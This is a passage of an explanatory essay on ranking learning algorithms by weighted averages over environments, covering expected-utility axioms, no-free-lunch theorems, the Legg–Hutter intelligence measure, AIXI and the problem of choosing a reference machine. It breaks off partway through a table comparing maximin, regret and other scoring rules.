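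Randomising between two policies may not yield the average of their payoffs when somebody predicts the agent. Suppose a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000, which average $500,500, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two policies expects only $500. Wald's results therefore may not hold in a population that contains such predictors.

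They also need further conditions when there are infinitely many environments. Wald assumed forms of continuity and compactness, which roughly ensure that small changes have small effects and that sequences of options have limits within the set. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), Le Cam later weakened the conditions, for example by no longer requiring the set of decisions to be compact.

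Without such conditions, an undominated procedure may not be best for any weights. For example, no procedure dominates the sample average as an estimate of the mean of a normal distribution under squared error, but the sample average is not the best procedure for any prior. It is the limit of the best procedures for increasingly flat priors, and a completely flat prior over the whole number line cannot sum to one.

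*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the connection by allowing infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If the set of procedures includes all mixtures, a procedure is undominated exactly when it is best for some weights that are positive, though possibly infinitesimal, on every state.

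When the conditions hold, anyone who picks an undominated algorithm chooses as if they were averaging with some set of weights. This is a weak reason to rank algorithms by averages, because it doesn't determine which weights to use and is also true of people who pick an undominated algorithm for other reasons.

### The argument from lotteries

A more direct argument treats running an algorithm in an unknown environment as a lottery. If the environments are weighted equally, running A gives a 20% chance of scoring 100 and an 80% chance of scoring 30. Alexander and colleagues make this comparison exact for a broad class of averages. They prove that an agent's score over many environments equals, up to a constant factor, its performance in one suitably mixed environment.

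If choosing an algorithm is choosing a lottery, a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its part on rivals to expected utility, gives four axioms for preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if a first lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
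- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

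The theorem supports averaging payoffs only if they already measure how someone values risky prospects. If the payoffs in the table were dollars and utility were the square root of dollars, the equally weighted average utilities would be 6.38 for A, 6.40 for B and 6.00 for C, so B would rank first instead of A.

### Unknown probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but populations of environments often do not. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why this might matter. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires black to have a probability below one third and the second requires it to be above one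 third.

Leonard Savage's version of the theory derives probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. However, it assumes that for every outcome, some act produces that outcome in every state. For algorithms, this would mean that for every possible payoff, some algorithm gets that payoff in every environment. B gets 41 in every environment, but a realistic collection of algorithms is unlikely to contain such an algorithm for every payoff.

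Another option is to use a range of weights. If the weight on environment 1 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, then A, B and C are each best for some weight in the range. Under a rule Isaac Levi proposed, all three pass the first test for a permissible choice. Using a range means we don't have to claim to know the exact weight, but it leaves the three algorithms unranked.

### Concern for risk

Averaging also cannot represent a separate concern with risk. A utility function can show that extra money becomes less and less valuable to someone. But the encyclopedia describes two coffee drinkers who would both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy each cup equally but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. A utility function that levels off after one cup describes the first drinker well but misdescribes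 the second.

Maurice Allais gave an example in 1953 of preferences that no utility function fits. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, so preferring the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other violates independence.

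Lara Buchak's risk-weighted rule allows such preferences. It starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(q) = q, the result is the ordinary average. If r(q) = q², unlikely improvements count for less. With equal weights on the five environments, the scores are then:

| Algorithm | Calculation | Risk-weighted score |
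|---|---|---|
| A | 30 + 0.2² × 70 | 32.8 |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 10 + 0.8² × 35 | 32.4 |

B now wins easily, even though the payoffs and probabilities that made A best on average haven't changed. Defenders of averaging reply that people who violate independence can end up making plans they later want to abandon, or turning down free information. Buchak and others dispute how damaging this is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also discusses a long-run defence of averaging in its part on expected utility. Over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average gain is very likely to be close to the expected value. A designer who installs an algorithm in a million machines therefore has a good reason to look at its average, provided that each machine draws its environment independently. If all the machines share a single unknown environment,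 their results vary together, and installing A in all of them still has an 80% chance of yielding 30 per machine.

### Comparing payoffs across environments

Averaging A's payoffs treats a gain of 10 in environment 1 as worth the same as a gain of 10 in environment 2. This is correct if the payoffs come from one designer's utility function over the outcomes in all the environments. If the payoffs are points in unrelated games, somebody has to decide how much a point in one game is worth in another.

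One common approach is to divide every payoff by the best payoff that any compared algorithm gets in the same environment. In the table, that means dividing by 100 in environment 1 and by 45 in the others:

| Algorithm | Environment 1 | Environments 2–5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| B | 0.410 | 0.911 | 0.811 |
| C | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.820 |

C now comes first and A last, the reverse of the original ranking. Rescaling has changed how much each environment counts, although the weights appear equal. In the sum Σ w(E) · u(X, E), dividing an environment's payoffs by 100 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 100. When the weights are rescaled to sum to one, environment 1 has a weight of 9/89, or about 0.101. This is below 4/35, so C wins, which matches the earlier table of weights.

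By contrast, adding the same number to every algorithm's payoff in an environment raises or lowers every average by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking. Averaging therefore requires payoffs to be in the same unit across environments, but their zero points can differ.

Dividing by the best payoff also makes the weights depend on which algorithms are included. Without A, the lowest-ranked algorithm, the best payoff in environment 1 would be B's 41. B would then average 0.929 and C 0.849, which would reverse their order.

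Economists face the same problem when they try to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose paralysed husband may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But if money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies a chance of only about 82%. We can infer from her choices only the product of probability and utility in each state.

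The standard solution is to assume that the same amount of money has the same utility in every state. Tsakas quotes Savage as saying of the difficulty that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Someone ranking algorithms can choose the weights directly rather than infer them from behaviour. But calling the weights equal means little until the payoffs have a common unit.

### Averages that do not converge

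With infinitely many environments, a weighted average might not exist. Suppose environment n has weight 1/2ⁿ and algorithm X gets a payoff of 2ⁿ there. Each environment adds 1 to X's score, so the score is infinite. This is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. An algorithm Y that gets one more than X in every environment also has an infinite score, so averaging cannot separate X and Y, even though Y strictly dominates X.

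Negative payoffs can make matters worse by leaving the score undefined. In the Pasadena game, a variant by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, the contributions to expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in that order, but rearranging them can give any total, and a population of environments has no privileged order.

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, found that such cases are unavoidable in a very broad population of environments. De Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations so far, where a computable function sets a positive lower limit on each of these probabilities. De Blanc proved that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the utility function is bounded, meaning that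 its values stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can have enormous outputs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on a given input, leaving out those that never finish. B(n) exceeds each computable function for infinitely many n. The probabilities of environments built from these programs shrink no faster than some computable function. If utility is unbounded, there are therefore infinitely many environments for which utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

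De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the argument to agents that keep acting and observing. If utility is a computable function of what the agent perceives and is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. More evidence does not fix this, because any finite record of observations is compatible with environments that later produce vast amounts of utility.

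### Bounded and discounted payoffs

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid undefined averages, including a smaller population of environments and a utility function that no program can compute. The simplest is to bound utility, which ensures that every average exists. Soares does this by keeping every payoff between 0 and 1.

The axioms give some support to this repair. As *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) reports, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1970 that utility must be bounded if it satisfies the conditions of the expected utility theorem. The reason is easiest to see with continuity, which requires some mixture of a better and a worse option to be exactly as good as a middling one. If a lottery had infinite expected utility, so would any mixture that gave it a positive probability and otherwise paid something finite, and no such mixture could be exactly as good as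 a middling prize.

Mark Colyvan proposed keeping unbounded payoffs and instead averaging the differences between two algorithms' payoffs. In the St Petersburg example, Y beats X by 1 in every environment, so its weighted average lead is 1 and Y ranks higher, as dominance requires. But for other pairs, the differences may also have no average.

Even when utility is bounded, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button at step n, and 0 if it never does. Its utility stays below 1, but pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity here means roughly that events make less and less difference the further they are in the future.

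If an agent receives a reward at every step, its payoff in a single environment may be an infinite sum. Discounting keeps the sum finite by multiplying the reward at step i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) points out that discounting also determines how much early rewards count compared with later ones.

They illustrate this with an environment that pays 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. One agent always chooses at random. A second chooses action 0 for 100 steps, then action 1 until step 5,000, and chooses at random after that. The first agent does better early on, the second does better for a long time afterwards, and eventually they do equally well. The first agent has the higher discounted total with γ = 0.99, and the second has the higher total with γ = 0.999. The ranking switches at about γ = 0.993.

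To avoid choosing γ, Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in each environment never exceed 1. The timing of rewards then becomes part of each environment. They consider the objection that a real universe need not obey such a limit. They reply that rewards come from a goal system that interprets what happens in the universe, not from the universe itself, and that the limit can be part of that system. Even with this limit, equally weighted environments can differ in influence. One that can give a total reward of at most 0.1 has a tenth of the influence of one that can give 1.

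*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that there is no general way to know whether a program will stay within the cap. Discounting would solve this problem, but it gives the least weight to the later steps, when an agent has probably learned the most. The paper instead uses trials of fixed length with bounded, undiscounted rewards.

If an environment can end early, we also have to decide what reward an agent gets after the end. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 1 at every step or try for a reward of 2, with a 50% chance on each try that the environment ends before the agent receives it. With γ = 1/2 and nothing after the end, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward but still count the time after the end as zero, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk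 is worth −1/3, so the risky policy wins. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if every algorithm collects it for the same number of steps.

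## Where the weights on environments come from

A small change in the weights can put algorithm A, B or C first, so anyone who ranks algorithms by their averages has to justify the weights. Equal weights may seem to need the least justification because they favour no environment.

### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied equal weights in search problems. An algorithm searches a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from a finite list. At each step it uses the values found so far to pick an unvisited point, then learns that point's value. Its performance can be any function of the sequence of values it finds, so computing time does not count. An environment is one assignment of values to points, and the population contains every possible assignment with equal weight.

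Under these assumptions, any two algorithms have the same average performance after the same number of steps. An algorithm that climbs towards high values does no better on average than one that heads downhill or one that picks points at random.

For example, suppose there are three boxes, each of which is empty or contains $1. An algorithm opens two boxes and keeps what it finds. The Clusterer and the Alternator both open box 1 first. If it contains money, the Clusterer opens box 2 next, and otherwise it opens box 3. The Alternator does the opposite.

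| Dollars in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Clusterer gets | Alternator gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Whatever an algorithm finds in box 1, each of the other boxes contains money in exactly half of the remaining environments. The algorithm therefore learns nothing about the other boxes from the first, and no rule for picking the second box can help.

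If we remove the two environments in which full and empty boxes alternate (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1), the Clusterer averages about $1.17 and the Alternator about $0.83. The Clusterer's total is $2 higher than the Alternator's over the six remaining environments and $2 lower over the two we removed. Wolpert and Macready's theorem implies that such differences always cancel over the full population.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that equal weights produce a tie between all algorithms if and only if the population is closed under permutation. This means that if the population contains one assignment of values, it also contains every rearrangement of those values among the points. The population of six fails this test because it contains 0, 0, 1 but not 0, 1, 0. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty populations that can be formed from the eight environments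 in the table pass. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to pass.

The theorem still matters in practice when the weights are unequal. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that unequal weights do not by themselves justify any particular algorithm. If we average over all possible sets of weights, instead of over environments, the algorithms tie again. Knowing that the boxes follow some pattern helps us choose between the Clusterer and the Alternator only if we know something about the pattern. Wolpert uses equal weights to show that an algorithm's average depends on how well the algorithm matches the weights, and never meant the theorem as an argument for equal weights.

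The theorem also holds only if algorithms never revisit a point. Suppose there are two buttons, each of which always pays $1 or always pays nothing, and an agent may press twice. With equal weights on the four possible environments, an agent that always presses the first button averages $1. An agent that presses the first button, then presses it again if it paid and switches if it did not, averages $1.25. The second agent does better, even under equal weights, because it can return to a button that paid.

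Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that agents that act repeatedly can still all receive the same score. He considers environments with finitely many states that can never return to an earlier state. If environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard thinks the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People nevertheless learn to predict it, because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps agents predict their future.

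### Weighting environments by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure with this property to formalise the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their population contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This population is infinite, so its members cannot all have the same positive weight.

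The weights come from considering an agent that does not know which environment it is in. Many hypotheses will fit whatever it has observed, and by Occam's razor it should choose the simplest. Intelligence tests already reward this choice. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number. An agent that uses Occam's razor will do well on average only if simple environments get more weight.

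Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen universal computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter number all the environments in their population and define K(E) as the complexity of environment E's number.

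Each bit of a program has two possible values, so each extra bit halves the weight. The score of an algorithm X is then

Υ(X) = Σ 2^(−K(E)) · V(X, E)

where V(X, E) is the total reward that X can expect in E. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to at most one, because the reference machine only accepts programs that are not the beginning of another program. They may add up to less than one, but this does not affect the ranking.

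A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, since it could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight such an environment by its complexity, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world, not to the best way of acting in it.

Hibbard objects that Occam's razor favors short answers, while the environments in this test are the questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. He concedes that the weights cannot keep increasing with program length, since infinitely many weights with a finite total must approach zero. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the related worry that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

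No program can calculate K for every input, so Legg and Hutter ranked some simple agents by argument instead:

- An agent that acts at random scores low, because it misses even the simplest regularities.
- IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in most others.
- An agent that records which action has paid best after each observation beats both, because many environments contain regularities it can use.
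- Remembering the last two steps improves on this. Such an agent can learn to alternate between two actions when only alternation pays.
- Planning two steps ahead is better again. It lets an agent climb a playground slide, which pays nothing, for the larger reward of sliding down.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score if the agent and the scorer use the same reference machine. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(E)) as its prior, updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes its environment, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. As the previous section explained, choosing in this way also gives the highest weighted average before any observation, and this average is the Legg–Hutter score.

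Other agents can still beat AIXI in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?". The player keeps the note after answering "Yes" and loses it after answering "No". An intelligent player will have learned to answer "Yes" by the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A player who didn't notice the pattern might survive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the formal result that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

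AIXI is not computable either, but a computable agent can come as close to its score as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for agents whose future rewards are discounted. The agent can store in a table what AIXI would do for the first k steps and act arbitrarily afterwards. If k is large enough, the remaining rewards barely affect the score.

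### How much the reference machine matters

K depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. If a program of q bits lets a second machine imitate the first, then switching to the second machine adds at most q bits to the complexity of any string. Legg and Hutter note that q will be small for reasonable machines.

This guarantee is much weaker for weights than for lengths. A difference of one bit can double a weight, and a difference of 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million. In the table of algorithms A, B and C, doubling the weight on environment 1 from 0.1 to 0.2 reversed the ranking.

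Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and they expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also report that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Hibbard proved that some such limit is necessary. Choose any environment E in the population and any margin ε above zero. Then there is a reference machine for which every agent X satisfies

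V(X, E)/2 ≤ Υ(X) < V(X, E)/2 + ε

The proof builds the machine from an ordinary one. The new machine runs E when its program is the single bit 1. To run any other environment, its program must be n + 1 zeros followed by a program for the ordinary machine. E therefore has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together weigh less than 1/2ⁿ. With n = 10, their total weight is less than 0.001, so E alone determines the ranking of any two agents whose rewards in E differ by at least 0.002.

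The chosen environment can be one designed to defeat a particular agent. Hibbard describes an environment that gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of the first n steps and gives another agent a reward of 1. If most of the value lies in those steps, the other agent will score higher than AIXI under a reference machine that gives this environment a high weight. This does not contradict AIXI's optimality, because the scorer's reference machine now differs from AIXI's.

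### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter studied how a bad reference machine affects AIXI. They call a set of weights a *universal prior* if it gives every environment in their population a positive weight. This class is broader than the weights given by the formula 2^(−K(E)), but they also build the reference machines that produce their bad priors.

One of these, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent whose rewards count only for the first m steps and which chooses between two actions at each step. The machine reads the first m bits of a program as a list of instructions for flipping the agent's actions. A 1 in the third place, for example, swaps the agent's third action for the other one. All lists of flips have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect the expected outcome. Every policy is therefore optimal, and all agents tie, as under the no-free-lunch theorem. Leike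 and Hutter call this machine unnatural, partly because its shortest program is longer than m bits.

A *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy one chooses, such as always pressing the left button. The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds an environment that behaves as that prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. A small number ε sets the added environment's weight, which is about 99% when ε = 0.01. Departing from the policy is then worth less than 0.01, because it can bring reward only in the environments that share the remaining 1%. Following the policy is worth its expected reward under the ordinary prior, so if that is more than 0.01, following it is the only optimal choice.

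Experience does not correct the mistake, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations as long as AIXI follows the policy. A pure predictor does not have this problem, since it sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent learns only about the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep following it and earn an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would earn about 1/2. But if AIXI cares only about its next reward, threats about the future can't affect it, and it predicts well.

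The same construction undermines the score. Leike and Hutter prove these results for any margin ε above zero, however small:

| What is fixed | What one can choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer's prior | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| AIXI's prior | The scorer's prior | AIXI scores at most ε, and some other policy at least 1 − ε |
| Any computable policy | The scorer's prior | The policy scores within ε of the highest possible score |

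The middle row requires only one extra environment, which gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the same as AIXI's and the maximum reward forever otherwise. The scorer gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε. The bottom row covers even a policy of doing nothing.

If all the weights are in dispute, going back to dominance does not help either, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is undominated, or *Pareto optimal*. Their proof covers any population that includes all the environments in their class. Suppose a rival does better than policy X in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some sequence of observations. Another environment in the class reproduces that sequence, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as X does and 0 forever to any other agent. X does better than the rival there, so the rival does not dominate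 X.

This environment responds only to what the agent does, so limiting the population to fair problems would not exclude it. It is also simple enough that the result holds in much smaller populations.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. They also mention a standard that does not depend on the machine, *weak asymptotic optimality*, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value to approach zero over time in every environment. AIXI does not meet this standard, but an agent called BayesExp, which explores more, does. However, the standard compares an agent with the best it can still achieve from its present situation, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap can satisfy it. BayesExp also has to try actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

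### Attempts to choose a machine

Markus Müller looked for a natural way to weight the machines themselves. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and tried to find the long-run share of time spent on each. Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of shares exists.

Another option is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude many machines. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. Simulation in the other direction needs a longer program, but its length grows only with the complexity of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε.

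A stricter definition of "universal" would not help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) distinguishes three definitions in use. The weakest requires a machine to be able to produce every possible output. Another requires it to give every output at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other machine gives it. The strictest requires it to emulate every other machine when given a suitable prefix. Hibbard's machine satisfies even this definition if the ordinary machine does, because a prefix of n + 1 zeros makes it run the ordinary machine.

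*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them. It argues that the exact choice of machine matters little if certain constants are small, but this argument concerns bounds on learning and prediction, where a small constant is harmless. Agreeing on a machine would make agents' scores comparable, but it would not show that the agreed weights were right.

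*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. A similar standard for rankings would rule out almost all of them. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. So if two policies act differently in a situation that both can reach during that lifetime, each outscores the other under some universal prior.

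Universal priors are still used despite these results. *From AGI to ASI* describes the universal prior as mathematically motivated from first principles and not arbitrary. This reasonably describes the rule that each extra bit halves the weight, but that rule does not determine which machine to use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a successor to AIXI, accepts that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and gives the dogmatic prior as its example.

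### An early practical test

The theorems show what can happen with a badly chosen machine, but not whether an ordinary choice would cause trouble. Shane Legg and Joel Veness tried an ordinary machine in their 2011 paper *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, so they could generate environments by writing programs at random. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K.

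In each cycle, the program read the agent's recent actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six kinds of agent. For most, they sampled 10,000 programs per test, and in the main comparison the memory tape could hold five different symbols. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in this order, from worst to best:

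| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how valuable each action is after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for later rewards |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures |

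Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter episodes the scores fell, and only MC-AIXI changed its place. It learned slowly, so it needed long episodes to overtake simpler agents. Episode length therefore affected the ranking even though the reference machine stayed the same.

The results were qualitatively similar with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, and when the order of rewards and observations was swapped. Legg and Veness were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried. But these were small changes to one machine, and the agents were general learning methods not designed for or against BF. The test is therefore only weak evidence for Legg and Hutter's expectation about natural machines, and no evidence about the adversarial machines described by Hibbard and by Leike and Hutter.

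### The frequencies an agent will meet

Legg and Veness also considered more complex reference machines. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. They thought the best complex machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge's weight equalled its real-world likelihood. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would be a partial step towards this. Hibbard similarly recommended an ordinary numerical programming language, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

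A designer who weights each environment by its real frequency can predict an algorithm's average payoff. For example, an environment that the algorithm will meet in 20% of its uses gets a weight of 0.2. The usual objection is that nobody knows these frequencies. Wolpert and Macready agree that even writing down a plausible distribution is often hard. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that suit the instances researchers care about, but the distribution of those instances remains implicit.

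A designer can rank algorithms without knowing the exact frequencies of the environments. In the table of A, B and C, B ranks first whenever the weight on environment 1 is between about 0.114 and 0.157. Suppose a designer records 100 uses and finds environment 1 in 13 of them. The usual 95% margin of error gives a range from about 0.06 to 0.20, and each of the three algorithms ranks first for some weights in that range. If 10,000 uses give the same proportion, the range narrows to about 0.123 to 0.137, and B ranks first throughout.

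This calculation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Wolpert shows that records alone cannot justify this assumption. He imagines two professors who each supply a search algorithm for every problem they receive. One forecaster predicts that the professor who has won more often will keep doing so, and another predicts that the other professor will start to win more often. If all possible universes have equal weight, the two forecasters do equally well on unseen problems.

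Under equal weights, choosing the algorithm that did worst on held-out data also works just as well as choosing the one that did best, even though most scientists would consider the latter sound practice. Wolpert does not recommend choosing the worst one. He notes that scientists often argue about whether to prefer simple or smooth hypotheses, but nobody questions the assumption behind held-out tests, even though it is very hard to state mathematically.

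Frequencies can also depend on which algorithm the designer chooses, as with the player who always chose scissors. An agent that predictably gives in to threats may receive more of them. In such cases, a record of past opponents shows only how they treated the old algorithm, and the designer would have to estimate how common each type of opponent is. For problems with very reliable predictors, such as Newcomb's, there may be no useful record.

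### Whether the winner is built into the weights

An algorithm has an advantage if its built-in prior matches the scorer's weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy has the highest Legg–Hutter score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal under the prior that supplies the score's weights. AIXI uses that same prior, so its first place looks circular. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI.

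The three boxes give a simple test of the charge. Imagine one Bayesian who gives equal weight to the six environments without strict alternation, and another who gives equal weight to the two with it. The Clusterer's policy is optimal for the first Bayesian and the Alternator's for the second. Here is how the two policies score under each set of weights:

| Scorer's weights | Clusterer | Alternator |
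|---|---|---|
| The first Bayesian's | $1.17 | $0.83 |
| The second Bayesian's | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Equal weights on all eight | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Each policy wins when the scorer shares the beliefs behind it. If the only reason to use the first set of weights were that the Clusterer wins under them, we would learn nothing about the Clusterer from its win. The win would be informative if someone had examined many real rows of boxes and found that full boxes tend to be next to each other.

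Using AIXI's score as evidence for AIXI is therefore circular. So is claiming that the universal prior refutes the no-free-lunch theorem. Legg and Hutter are right that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. But Wolpert objects that similar arguments merely assume a particular prior and show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorem.

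The charge has less force against the measure itself. Legg and Hutter's case for favouring simple environments rests on Occam's razor, which people accepted long before anyone defined AIXI. The measure can also rank agents that do not contain the scorer's prior, as Legg and Veness did. Nobody designed Q-learning, the method behind three of their agents, to do well on random BF programs, so its success there was not guaranteed.

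The defence from Occam's razor is incomplete because it supports a general preference for simplicity but does not select a reference machine. A scorer could check how much the choice of machine matters by fixing several machines before seeing the algorithms and reporting which rankings hold for all of them. Leike and Hutter's results imply that no ranking would hold for every universal prior, but a designer may only need one that holds for the priors somebody has a reason to use.

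## Worst case, regret and other rules without averaging

Some scoring rules do not use weights, so they can rank algorithms even when no set of weights can be justified. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recalls that Abraham Wald thought it reasonable to look for the procedure with the best worst case when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Other rules keep the weights but combine the payoffs differently.

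### Four rules applied to the example

*Maximin*, the rule Wald had in mind, ranks algorithms by their lowest payoff. An algorithm's *regret* in an environment is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any compared algorithm gets there. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, ranks algorithms by their largest regret, smallest first. Other rules rank algorithms by their median payoff or by the geometric mean of their payoffs, which for five payoffs is the fifth root of the payoffs' product.

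In the table of algorithms A, B and C, the best payoff is 100 in environment 1 and 45 in the other four. A's regret is therefore 0 in environment 1 and 15 elsewhere. B's is 59 and 4, and C's is 90 and 0. The four rules give these scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff (maximin) | 30 | 41 | 10 | B |
| Largest regret (smallest is best) | 15 | 59 | 90 | A |
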